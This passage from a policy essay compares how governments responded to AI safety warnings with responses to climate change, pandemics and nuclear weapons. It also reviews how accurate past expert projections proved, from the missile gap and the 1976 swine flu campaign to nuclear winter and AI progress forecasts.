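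Access has improved most, because several governments now have institutes that AI safety researchers can join. Cross accepts that people can work inside government and still count as experts, provided they keep their own professional judgement. However, access to officials is different from authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, on talks between the United States and China, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the bodies that know most about testing AI models often lack the power to regulate and the bodies with that power lack specialists.

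AI safety only partly meets the condition on data and institutional fit. Evaluations now produce plenty of data on what models can do, such as how often they complete a simulated cyberattack. But nobody can yet count the victims of a technology before anyone has used it, a problem Belfield noted. The fit with existing institutions depends on what researchers ask for. Testing models for their use in cyberattacks or biological weapons suits security agencies, which have long studied such threats, but almost no part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China has reason to slow development.

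The timing is now less favourable for researchers, as Belfield expected. The EU has passed its AI Act and members of Congress are fighting over competing bills, so researchers can no longer define the subject before politicians take sides. New capabilities can reopen the technical phase, as happened with the 2026 American order on cyberattacks, but only for the specific danger each one raises.

The safety community's rivals have also organised, and their message is simpler than anything the community has agreed on. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry's largest companies spread the same message through advertisements and white papers. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued,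 in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk from AI was Chinese dominance.

The supporters of AI safety are a looser coalition. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that "safety" in Biden's 2023 executive order covered civil rights and job disruption as well as biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors. The vagueness helped different groups support one document without agreeing on which danger should come first.

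The narrower community of AI safety researchers is much more cohesive. It has most of what Cross thinks makes experts cohesive, including shared training and frequent informal meetings. But critics cite the same closeness as evidence of insularity, and it involves the kind of social ties through which Kwak thinks cultural capture works. Cohesion makes a group of experts more persuasive whether or not they are right, so it helps to explain AI safety's influence without making that influence more legitimate.

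Another weakness of the framework is that it has so many conditions that a researcher can nearly always find one that was missing when experts failed. Löblová lists four explanations for the long delay over health technology assessment in the EU, and says only further research could show which are most plausible. The conditions are useful for comparing fields, but they cannot predict much about any one field.

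### Did AI safety gain lasting influence?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) argues that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but failed to achieve lasting influence in either country. If so, it can hardly have captured either government. Kalish attributes the failure to competition between great powers. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political divisions and pressure to deregulate followed, and strategic rivalry again took priority. The Chinese state endorsed principles of AI ethics and gave experts a place in its institutions, but its policy still put ideological conformity and national security first.

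Frazier had reached a similar judgement in May 2024, observing that the call for a moratorium had attracted attention but done nothing to slow AI down. Frazier also wondered whether the community was a movement or just a collection of people with "somewhat vague concerns".

Events soon seemed to confirm Kalish's view of the United States. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts that Trump revoked Biden's executive order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The following month, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. But the US centre survived under new names, and by May 2026 the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had attacked.

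China does not fit the verdict neatly either. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China has also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and the need for international coordination, while investing heavily in AI. Talk and a new association are weak evidence of influence over policy, but they are more than one would expect from Kalish's account.

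Kalish's cases also end about a year after the first AI safety institutes opened. A study of arms control that stopped in 1962 would have found many well-placed experts but no treaty limiting missile defences. Kalish's point about state interests does hold up, since the parts of the AI safety agenda that have lasted best in Washington also serve national security. This fits Adler's history, in which the experts supplied the ideas and the government decided which to use.

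The revocation of the 2023 order on the day a new president took office is the best reply to the claim that AI safety researchers control policy, because a group in control would not have lost so much that day. It is a weaker reply to narrower charges, because RAND's influence on parts of the order was real while the order lasted, and a group can capture one decision without having lasting power.

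Some people who want cooperation with China think researchers have too little contact with governments. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends including more scientists in unofficial and semi-official talks between the two countries, much as Pugwash did. Sandia is a nuclear weapons laboratory and has experience with nuclear arms control. The China Focus essay says that research on AI governance rarely reaches policymakers, and it proposes moving researchers into government as one of three remedies. Critics of the fellowships object to this kind of move.

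### Where the comparison is weakest

AI safety has fewer sources of funding than climate science, which many governments fund through their ordinary research budgets. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich said that the small safety organisations clustered in the East Bay near San Francisco had formal or informal connections to Open Philanthropy or to the effective altruist and rationalist communities. His account carries some weight because he had spent a year at the US centre, the government body these organisations hoped to influence, but it doesn't show who decides what they conclude.

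Concentrated funding has precedents, not all of them reassuring. The US military dominated funding for early nuclear strategy, and the Gates Foundation came to dominate it for malaria research. But the foundation worked alongside health ministries and a WHO programme that had their own staff, and the programme's head was willing to complain. AI policy had no such counterweight in 2022, when Open Philanthropy was paying for the first Horizon fellows. Government funding for AI safety has since overtaken philanthropy and now provides one, so this part of the criticism describes the field's first years better than its present.

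The employment problem has not eased in the same way. Very few climate scientists work for oil companies, whereas AI companies employ many of the people who best understand the dangers of advanced AI. Frazier saw this as a reason to take their warnings seriously, because developers have the most to lose from heavy regulation. That argument assumes regulation would hurt developers, which critics such as Sacks deny.

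Belfield's better defence is that AI specialists can put pressure on their employers because they are scarce. In 2018, after some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Defense Department, the company announced it would not renew the contract. Few oil or tobacco workers have ever had such leverage. But scarcity also makes the companies' offers hard to refuse. Belfield cites a report that even specialists with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and shares, far more than a public institute can pay. And employees who stop their company from taking a contract they find immoral might not support a law that would reduce the value of their own shares.

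A similar conflict arose in arms control. In 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the leading figures at the Livermore weapons laboratory, met President Eisenhower and argued against banning nuclear tests, which their laboratory needed for its work. Eisenhower later also got advice from the President's Science Advisory Committee, which included physicists who knew as much about weapons as Teller did and disagreed with him. He opened negotiations on a test ban in 1958. The remedy was other experts, who could check the laboratory's claims because the government owned the weapons and the data.

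Drug regulators depend on companies in a similar way. The companies pay for most of the trials of their own products and employ the people who know those products best, a conflict of interest about as serious as the one in AI. But a company must give the regulator its trial results before it can sell a drug, whereas an AI company can release a model even if it refuses to let the UK institute or the US centre test it.

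## How long warnings took to produce government bodies

Even if AI safety researchers reached governments by ordinary routes, governments may have acted on their warnings unusually fast. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But any comparison with the older fields depends heavily on which warning is treated as the first and which government response counts. The institutes came 58 years after the best-known early essay on the subject, nearly nine years after a much-cited open letter from researchers, and five months after the statement on extinction.

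### Climate change

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius and the steam engineer Callendar predicted the warming that later scientists feared, but neither presented it as a danger. Arrhenius's *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896) contains the first calculation of how much carbon dioxide contributes to the greenhouse effect. Arrhenius thought people would need about 1,000 years to double the amount in the air and that a little warming would do no harm, according to Archer and Pierrehumbert's *The Sky is Rising!* (2011). Callendar's *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938) estimated that burning fuel was already warming the world by 0.003°C a year. Callendar was pleased because he expected the warming to hold off the "deadly glaciers" and improve harvests at high latitudes, according to the University of Reading.

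Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* dates the first official climate warning to November 1965. It came in an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report that also covered sewage, pesticides and detergents. Instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole had shown carbon dioxide rising by 1.36 per cent in five years. The five scientists who wrote the appendix expected a rise of about 25 per cent by 2000. They wrote that the resulting changes in climate "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings", but that nobody could yet predict them quantitatively. They asked for more measurements and suggested studying ways to cool the planet, such as scattering reflective particles over the oceans for about $500 million a year, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

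A usable estimate took another 14 years. In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the climate models, and nine scientists met for five days that July. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades. The foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

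One of the nine, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, chaired an international meeting at Villach in October 1980. The scientists there agreed that serious effects were probable enough to justify urgent research, but few people outside the field heard about it, according to the International Science Council. The better-known Villach meeting of 1985, whose WMO report appeared the following year, asked governments to start working on policy.

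Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 6 December in *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). The panel's first task included suggesting elements for a possible climate treaty, according to the IPCC. More than 140 states then negotiated the treaty in under 17 months, as Boisson de Chazournes recounts in *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. They adopted it in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. It required countries to report their emissions, but rich countries agreed only to aim to return to 1990 levels, which governments already knew would not be enough. Binding targets came with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in February 2005.

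### Pandemics

Pandemic preparedness has no clear first warning, because governments were imposing quarantines centuries before microbes were discovered. The usual modern starting point is the Institute of Medicine's *Emerging Infections* (1992), which warned against complacency. The appearance of HIV and the return of tuberculosis had led the committee that wrote it to believe the threat from microbes might intensify. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention followed with an official strategy in 1994.

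Congress passed the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* in December 2006. The act created an Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in the health department, with new authority to develop and buy medical countermeasures such as vaccines, according to ASPR's *Pandemic and All Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)*. Even this date is debatable, since Congress had created a forerunner of the position in 2002, after someone sent anthrax through the mail.

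The revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, required countries to tell the WHO about possible health emergencies of international concern. The WHO's member states adopted a separate pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, 33 years after *Emerging Infections*, but it takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. All these measures reformed a system that already had laws, laboratories and the WHO, so the pandemic timeline is a poor guide to how long governments take to build a new system.

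### Nuclear weapons

The first collective warning about a nuclear arms race came before anyone had used an atomic bomb. On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, signed a report to the US government. They argued that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control much harder. The report was secret, so the public could not press the government to act on it.

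In January 1946, seven months after the Franck Report, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up an Atomic Energy Commission, which was to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons. The commission failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, 16 years after the report. Nuclear physicists got a dedicated body faster than AI safety researchers did if the commission counts, but more slowly if only bodies that lasted count.

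Which binding rule came first is also open to dispute. An American law of 1946 put nuclear materials under government control, but it did not restrain the arms race that Franck's group feared. The Antarctic Treaty, in force from June 1961, banned nuclear explosions on one continent. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first treaty to restrict the superpowers' main testing programmes.

### Artificial intelligence

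The British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at all such tasks could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought human survival depended on building one soon, so the essay resembles Arrhenius's and Callendar's papers more than the Franck Report. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had given a plainer warning in *Science* in 1960.

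In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter signed by many leading AI researchers. The letter called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for regulation. In October 2016 the White House published an early official report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered the possibility of superintelligent AI and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

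OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the UK AI Safety Institute in November, as Araujo and colleagues recount. The American institute, also announced that month, took longer to become a working organisation. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute got a director in February 2024 and a head of AI safety in April. By October it had only about a dozen staff.

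Japan set up an institute in February 2024, completing what Araujo and colleagues call the first wave. By October 2024 the EU, Canada, France and Singapore had set up or announced similar bodies. The UN General Assembly created the UN AI panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, first met on 3 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

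Binding rules came before the AI safety institutes if one counts the reporting duties in President Biden's since-revoked executive order of October 2023. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, suit the comparison better because they are still law.

### The intervals compared

The table gives the number of years from each starting point to the first dedicated body and then to the first binding rule. The figures come from subtracting calendar years, so each may be out by almost a year.

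| Field | First body and first binding rule | From an early published prediction | From the first collective expert statement | From the first official report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | IPCC (1988); climate convention in force (1994) | Arrhenius, 1896: 92 and 98 | Villach, 1980: 8 and 14 | Presidential report, 1965: 23 and 29 |
| Pandemics | US preparedness post (2006); revised health regulations in force (2007) | No clear date | *Emerging Infections*, 1992: 14 and 15 | US disease control strategy, 1994: 12 and 13 |
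| Nuclear weapons | US arms control agency (1961); test ban treaty (1963) | H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, 1914: 47 and 49 | Franck Report, 1945: 16 and 18 | US plan for international control, 1946: 15 and 17 |
| AI | UK and US institutes (2023); EU duties in force (2025) | Good, 1965: 58 and 60 | Open letter, 2015: 8 and 10 | White House report, 2016: 7 and 9 |

AI safety took longer to get a government body than nuclear arms control did, but less time than climate science, counting from an early prediction. Counting from the first collective statement, it took about as long as climate science to get a body and was the quickest of the fields to get a binding rule. It was the quickest to get both counting from the first official report, but that report advised the government not to let such concerns affect policy, which makes it a strange starting point for measuring a response.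 The British government published its own paper on the risks of advanced AI in late October 2023. If that counts as the first official report to treat the danger as serious, AI safety got a body in about a week.

Other reasonable start or end points reverse the order. If we count from Villach in 1985, when scientists first asked for policy, climate science got a government body after three years. The wait was 25 years if we count from the 1980 meeting to the first climate rule, Kyoto's binding targets.

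The result also depends on which bodies are compared. The IPCC assesses research for many governments, so its nearest equivalent is the UN AI panel, not a national testing institute. The UN panel came ten years after the 2015 letter, slightly longer than the eight years between the first Villach meeting and the IPCC.

The response to AI safety warnings looks exceptionally fast mainly when counted from 2023. The institutes came in November, five months after the extinction statement in May. But the British government had already announced its taskforce in April, so the statement cannot have caused it. The time from ChatGPT's release to that announcement is a more informative measure. It was a little under five months, close to the roughly five and a half months between the bombing of Hiroshima and the UN's creation of its Atomic Energy Commission.

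### Why governments moved at different speeds

In both cases, something that specialists had discussed for years had suddenly become obvious to everyone. Anyone, including ministers, could try ChatGPT in a few minutes. When the White House played down superintelligence in 2016, the most famous AI system played the board game Go. Climate scientists had nothing comparable to show, because carbon dioxide is invisible and Charney and colleagues expected the oceans to hide much of the early warming.

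Disasters sped up the response in the older fields. The discovery of the ozone hole and the heat wave of 1988 made climate change seem more urgent, according to Boisson de Chazournes. The American preparedness law followed the anthrax letters, the SARS outbreak of 2003 and Hurricane Katrina, and the WHO agreement followed Covid-19. No AI catastrophe preceded the institutes, which is the best evidence that their creation was unusual, because officials normally wait until people have been hurt. Still, a vivid event may be enough to make governments act even if it proves little about the danger. The 1988 heat wave was weak evidence of a long-term change in climate, but it helped to create the IPCC.

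Cost probably explains more of the difference between creating a body and passing a rule. Britain's £100 million was a small sum for a national government, and the first institutes asked companies only for cooperation. Cutting emissions meant changing how whole economies obtained energy. In the talks that followed the IPCC's creation, oil exporters feared losing revenue, poorer countries feared for their development, and the United States refused any obligation to reduce emissions. These countries had little reason to fear a panel that reviewed research, so they could agree to the IPCC more easily than to emissions limits.

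Governments also move faster when they have an existing treaty or institution to copy. The head of the UN Environment Programme used the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases as a model for pursuing one on climate. The UN AI panel had the IPCC as a precedent. The American institute needed no new agency because President Biden had it set up inside NIST, which had been writing technical standards for decades. Franck's group was asking for international control of a weapon, which no institution had ever exercised.

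Congress had to pass laws to create the arms control agency and the preparedness post, but ministers in London and the president in Washington could set up AI institutes without legislation. That saved time, but it also made it easier for a later government to rename or redirect the institutes.

### What the new bodies could do

A count of years treats all these bodies as equivalent, although their powers differ widely.

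| Body | Creator | Main work | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Two UN agencies | Assesses research | None |
| US preparedness post | Congress | Plans for emergencies; develops and buys countermeasures | Limited; works largely through spending |
| US arms control agency | Congress | Advised the president; supported negotiations | None over weapons |
| UK institute | British ministers | Tests AI models; does research | None |
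| US centre | US president | Tests AI models; writes guidelines | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Oversees developers under the AI Act | Can support demands for information and fines |
| UN AI panel | UN General Assembly | Assesses research | None |

The first-wave institutes do three kinds of work, according to Araujo and colleagues: research, standards, and cooperation with other governments and industry. Testing AI models is part of all three. By May 2024 the UK institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could act on their own in ways that were hard to control, and whether users could get around their safeguards. It had also released its testing software publicly. As of October 2024 it was the only one of the three institutes to have published significant test results. The American institute had drafted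 guidelines on preventing misuse, while Japan's planned to use other countries' research instead of doing its own.

Unlike an assessment panel, a testing institute such as the UK's can discover that a particular model is dangerous before its public release, although it cannot stop the release. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperated partly because they feared tougher rules if they refused. That pressure depends on companies believing that a government is willing to legislate, so it weakens when politicians promise not to.

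The preparedness post is weaker than a regulator, but its officials can reduce the harm themselves by paying for a vaccine and storing it. They do not have to persuade anyone to stop doing something profitable, whereas an AI institute that finds a dangerous capability usually has to rely on the developer to fix it.

Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory power helped the first-wave institutes stay small, hire specialists and avoid political disputes. If so, the institutes were quick to set up partly because they were weak. The EU AI Office has a much stronger mandate, based on a law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. The first duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years after that proposal.

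### Speed as evidence of capture

A government might act quickly because an interested group controls it, or because the danger is real and the first step is cheap. Speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires a shift in policy away from the public interest. Delay can serve an industry at least as well as speed. Oil and coal companies could sell more fuel every year that governments put off limits on emissions.

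The spread of institutes to seven jurisdictions is modest evidence against capture, because one donor network would find it hard to control governments as different as those of Britain, Japan and Singapore. It is only modest because the decisions were not independent. The later governments could see what Britain had done, and several announced their plans around the summits that Britain had started, so if Britain's choice was mistaken, the others may have copied the mistake.

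An institution created quickly but with little power fits the charge of corrosive capture better than the charge that safety researchers took over the state. But governments also created weak advisory bodies in climate science, and the climate convention took effect only six years after the IPCC began. The EU's legal duties came two years after the first institutes, though the duties grew out of a separate process. Britain and the United States have no comparable national law, so the suspicion that voluntary testing replaced legislation applies more to them than to Europe.

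The change in the British taskforce's purpose deserves more attention than the speed of its creation. In the title of its April 2023 announcement, the government promised that the taskforce would help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, which sounds at least as much like industrial policy as a testing programme. By November the taskforce had become a safety institute. In between, the heads of three AI companies had met the prime minister, and the government had recruited well-known safety researchers. Officials may have changed course because those people persuaded them with good evidence, or because they heard from too few others. Records of whom the government consulted that summer, and what alternatives it considered, would help settle this.

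## Expert authority based on harms that have not yet occurred

The safety researchers whom the British government recruited in 2023 dealt largely with harms that had not yet occurred, which they projected from models, tests, scenarios or argument. Climate, public health and arms control experts also asked governments to act on projections, though some critics think that relying on them disqualifies the AI researchers' advice. Enough time has passed to compare many of the older fields' projections with events, and their accuracy ranges from very good to very poor.

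### How a projection becomes advice

Nuclear strategists used war games, in which officials and academics play rival governments in an invented crisis, and scenarios, in which analysts work out the consequences of a set of assumptions. These methods can expose a weakness planners had missed, such as bombers parked where one attack could destroy them all. They are little help in judging how likely an attack is, because their designers choose the crisis or the assumptions.

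Climate scientists use models to calculate how energy, air and water move through a simplified atmosphere and ocean. They first test a model by running it over the past century or so with the known changes in greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic dust, and checking whether it reproduces the recorded temperatures. A forecast is a harder test because modellers can't adjust uncertain settings to match a result they don't yet know. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA forecast that the eruption would cool the world by about 0.5°C by late 1992, and it cooled by roughly that much.

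Epidemic models track how a disease spreads from infected people to susceptible ones. An outbreak grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other person on average. People who hear a frightening forecast may stay at home, which can help keep infections below the number forecast.

AI safety researchers rely on capability tests, forecasts and expert surveys. A test may show that a model can write working attack software, but harm follows only if somebody also wants to use the model that way, gets past its safeguards and defeats the target's defenders. Survey respondents give one opinion that covers all of these steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. One reason to distrust such figures is that the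 respondents saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, whereas a year earlier the answer had been 2060.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) it would soon be able to fire at the United States. They had little direct evidence, so *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a secret joint estimate from February 1960, relied partly on reasoning about Soviet motives. The agencies calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need for various purposes, including a first strike on American nuclear forces, and assumed that the planners wanted about that many.

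By August the agencies had re-examined all their evidence and could not identify any operational launch site apart from the known test range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* acknowledged relying partly on "argument and analysis deduced from more general considerations". The agencies found that small differences in the assumptions changed the calculated requirement too much for it to be a reliable guide. Unable to agree on a forecast, they set out three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency said which it found most likely. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find launch sites was evidence, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

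American spy satellites settled much of the argument in 1961. The table compares the August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961, from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with revised figures from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and an October 1963 estimate in the State Department's published records.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1961 | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, 1963 |
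|---|---|---|
| February 1960, joint | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force dissent | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961, joint | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | 50 | 250 |
| October 1963, joint | | 105–120 |

The joint forecast for 1961 was about six to twenty times too high. Even the revised figure was probably too high, because the agencies concluded in 1963 that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site.

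The agencies did much better where they had better information. In August 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 250 launchers for medium-range missiles by mid-1961, and the new evidence suggested 250–300. Their revised ICBM forecast for 1963 was also about right. British analysts, who had very similar intelligence, came closer on ICBMs but did poorly on the shorter-range missiles. The two countries' analysts started from different assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted, and with so little evidence, their estimates depended largely on those assumptions.

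Greg Thielmann notes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers and stood to benefit from them, though he thinks its motives are hard to establish. John F. Kennedy used the Air Force's numbers in his 1960 presidential campaign. Thielmann also blames the errors on confusing what the Soviet Union could build with what it probably would build. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal talking paper, accepted that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it.

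### Two epidemics

In February 1976 a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall why a decision on vaccination seemed urgent. Nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and vaccine manufacturers were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise the eggs in which they grew vaccine. David Sencer, who then ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population. The justification in the memo to the health secretary was that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

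The campaign vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Early surveillance suggested it was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 extra cases. Officials stopped the campaign in December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

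Sencer and Millar still think officials should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake, and note that the $137 million cost was tiny compared with that of a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had warned of a pandemic in the New York Times that February, also defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg studied the episode at the new health secretary's request. In a chapter called *Reflections*, they criticise the way officials reached the decision more than the warning itself. Sencer had described a strong possibility of a pandemic and took pride in refusing to put a number on it. President Gerald Ford therefore had no reason to reconsider in July, because a pandemic was still possible even though no new cases had appeared. Sencer had also combined the decision to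 manufacture vaccine with the decision to inject it. Manufacturing was urgent because of the egg supply, but injections could have waited for a second outbreak of a stated size. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine. Sceptical state officials later said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, although nobody tested that claim.

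A pandemic warning can be reasonable even if the pandemic never arrives, just as insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. But without a stated probability, nobody can judge whether Sencer's warning was reasonable.

The best-known projection of the Covid-19 pandemic is hard to judge for a different reason: it covered only the case in which neither governments nor individuals responded to the virus. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that the virus would then kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The team assumed that each case would infect 2.4 other people and that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. Britain went into lockdown a week later. By the summer of 2022 more than 200,000 British death certificates had mentioned Covid-19, and the American toll had passed one million. Those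 totals neither confirm nor refute the projection, because governments and individuals did respond.

Ferguson also made a testable forecast that proved far too optimistic. On 25 March he told a parliamentary committee that deaths in Britain were unlikely to exceed 20,000 under the new restrictions. Deaths in hospital alone passed that number a month later. Critics who had called him an alarmist seldom mentioned this forecast.

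Programmers criticized the quality of the Imperial team's code when it became public. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge scientist outside the team, then ran the code and reproduced the main results. This check was useful but limited, because a program can run correctly even if its assumptions are wrong.

### Climate projections and nuclear winter

Climate science has the best forecasting record of the four fields. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. A climate projection combines a guess about future emissions with a calculation of how the climate will respond, and only the calculation tests the physics. After the paper adjusted for wrong guesses about emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were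 consistent. Hansen's 1988 projection was too high mainly because he expected more methane and refrigerant gases than the atmosphere received.

The check covers average global temperature, which is much easier to project than regional rainfall or the economic cost of a drought. It also took decades, so a government that had waited for the results before acting on the 1970s projections would not have acted until long after the climate convention.

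The nuclear winter dispute involved some of the same physics but has no such record, because the war it concerns has not happened. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), five American scientists started the dispute in 1983 with a paper in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and block enough sunlight to freeze the continents. Their model represented a single column of air and left out the oceans' warmth. Later studies in the 1980s moderated the most extreme results but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

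A partial test came in January 1991, when oil wells began burning in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the five, said on television that the smoke could cause crop failures across South Asia and perhaps much of the Northern Hemisphere. According to measurements reported in Discover (1992), most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and the monsoon did not fail, although temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F below normal. The soot was about half as dark as expected, so it absorbed less heat and rose less. It also mixed with water, which probably helped the rain remove it.

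Sagan's co-author Richard Turco replied that the Kuwait fires produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but Turco had used the nuclear winter methods to make the Kuwait forecast, and several of his assumptions about smoke had proved wrong.

Research on nuclear winter resumed in the 2000s with much better climate models. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, report that 150 million tonnes of soot would still bring freezing summers to much of the Northern Hemisphere, with effects lasting more than a decade. Even a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes could cool the world by more than 1°C. The main dispute now is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes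 that scientists divide largely by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, traces the steps from detonation to fire, smoke, changes in climate and famine, and concludes that each step adds uncertainty. It also criticises earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, far more than now exist. It gives no estimate of its own for how bad any particular war would be.

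The nuclear winter projection may have influenced leaders despite this uncertainty. Ronald Reagan mentioned it in a 1985 interview, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called it "a great stimulus to us", though both had several other reasons to cut their arsenals. Robock and colleagues believe that research on nuclear winter helped to end the arms race and to produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. They did some of this research and presented it to the diplomats who negotiated the treaty, so they know the history well but are not neutral judges of their own influence.

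### AI forecasts that have come due

Early forecasts of AI progress were often much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. More recently, in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists five years later.

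More recent forecasts have usually underestimated AI progress. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers expected machines to write high-school essays as well as people do by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a test of competition mathematics the following June. They predicted 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

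These results support safety researchers' claim that AI would advance faster than most people expected. They are much weaker support for the researchers' predictions of harm, since a model that solves harder problems need not cause harm. Forecasts of harm have been less accurate about timing. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its largest GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Deception with AI did become common a few years later, but with much better models.

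### What people have observed and what they still project

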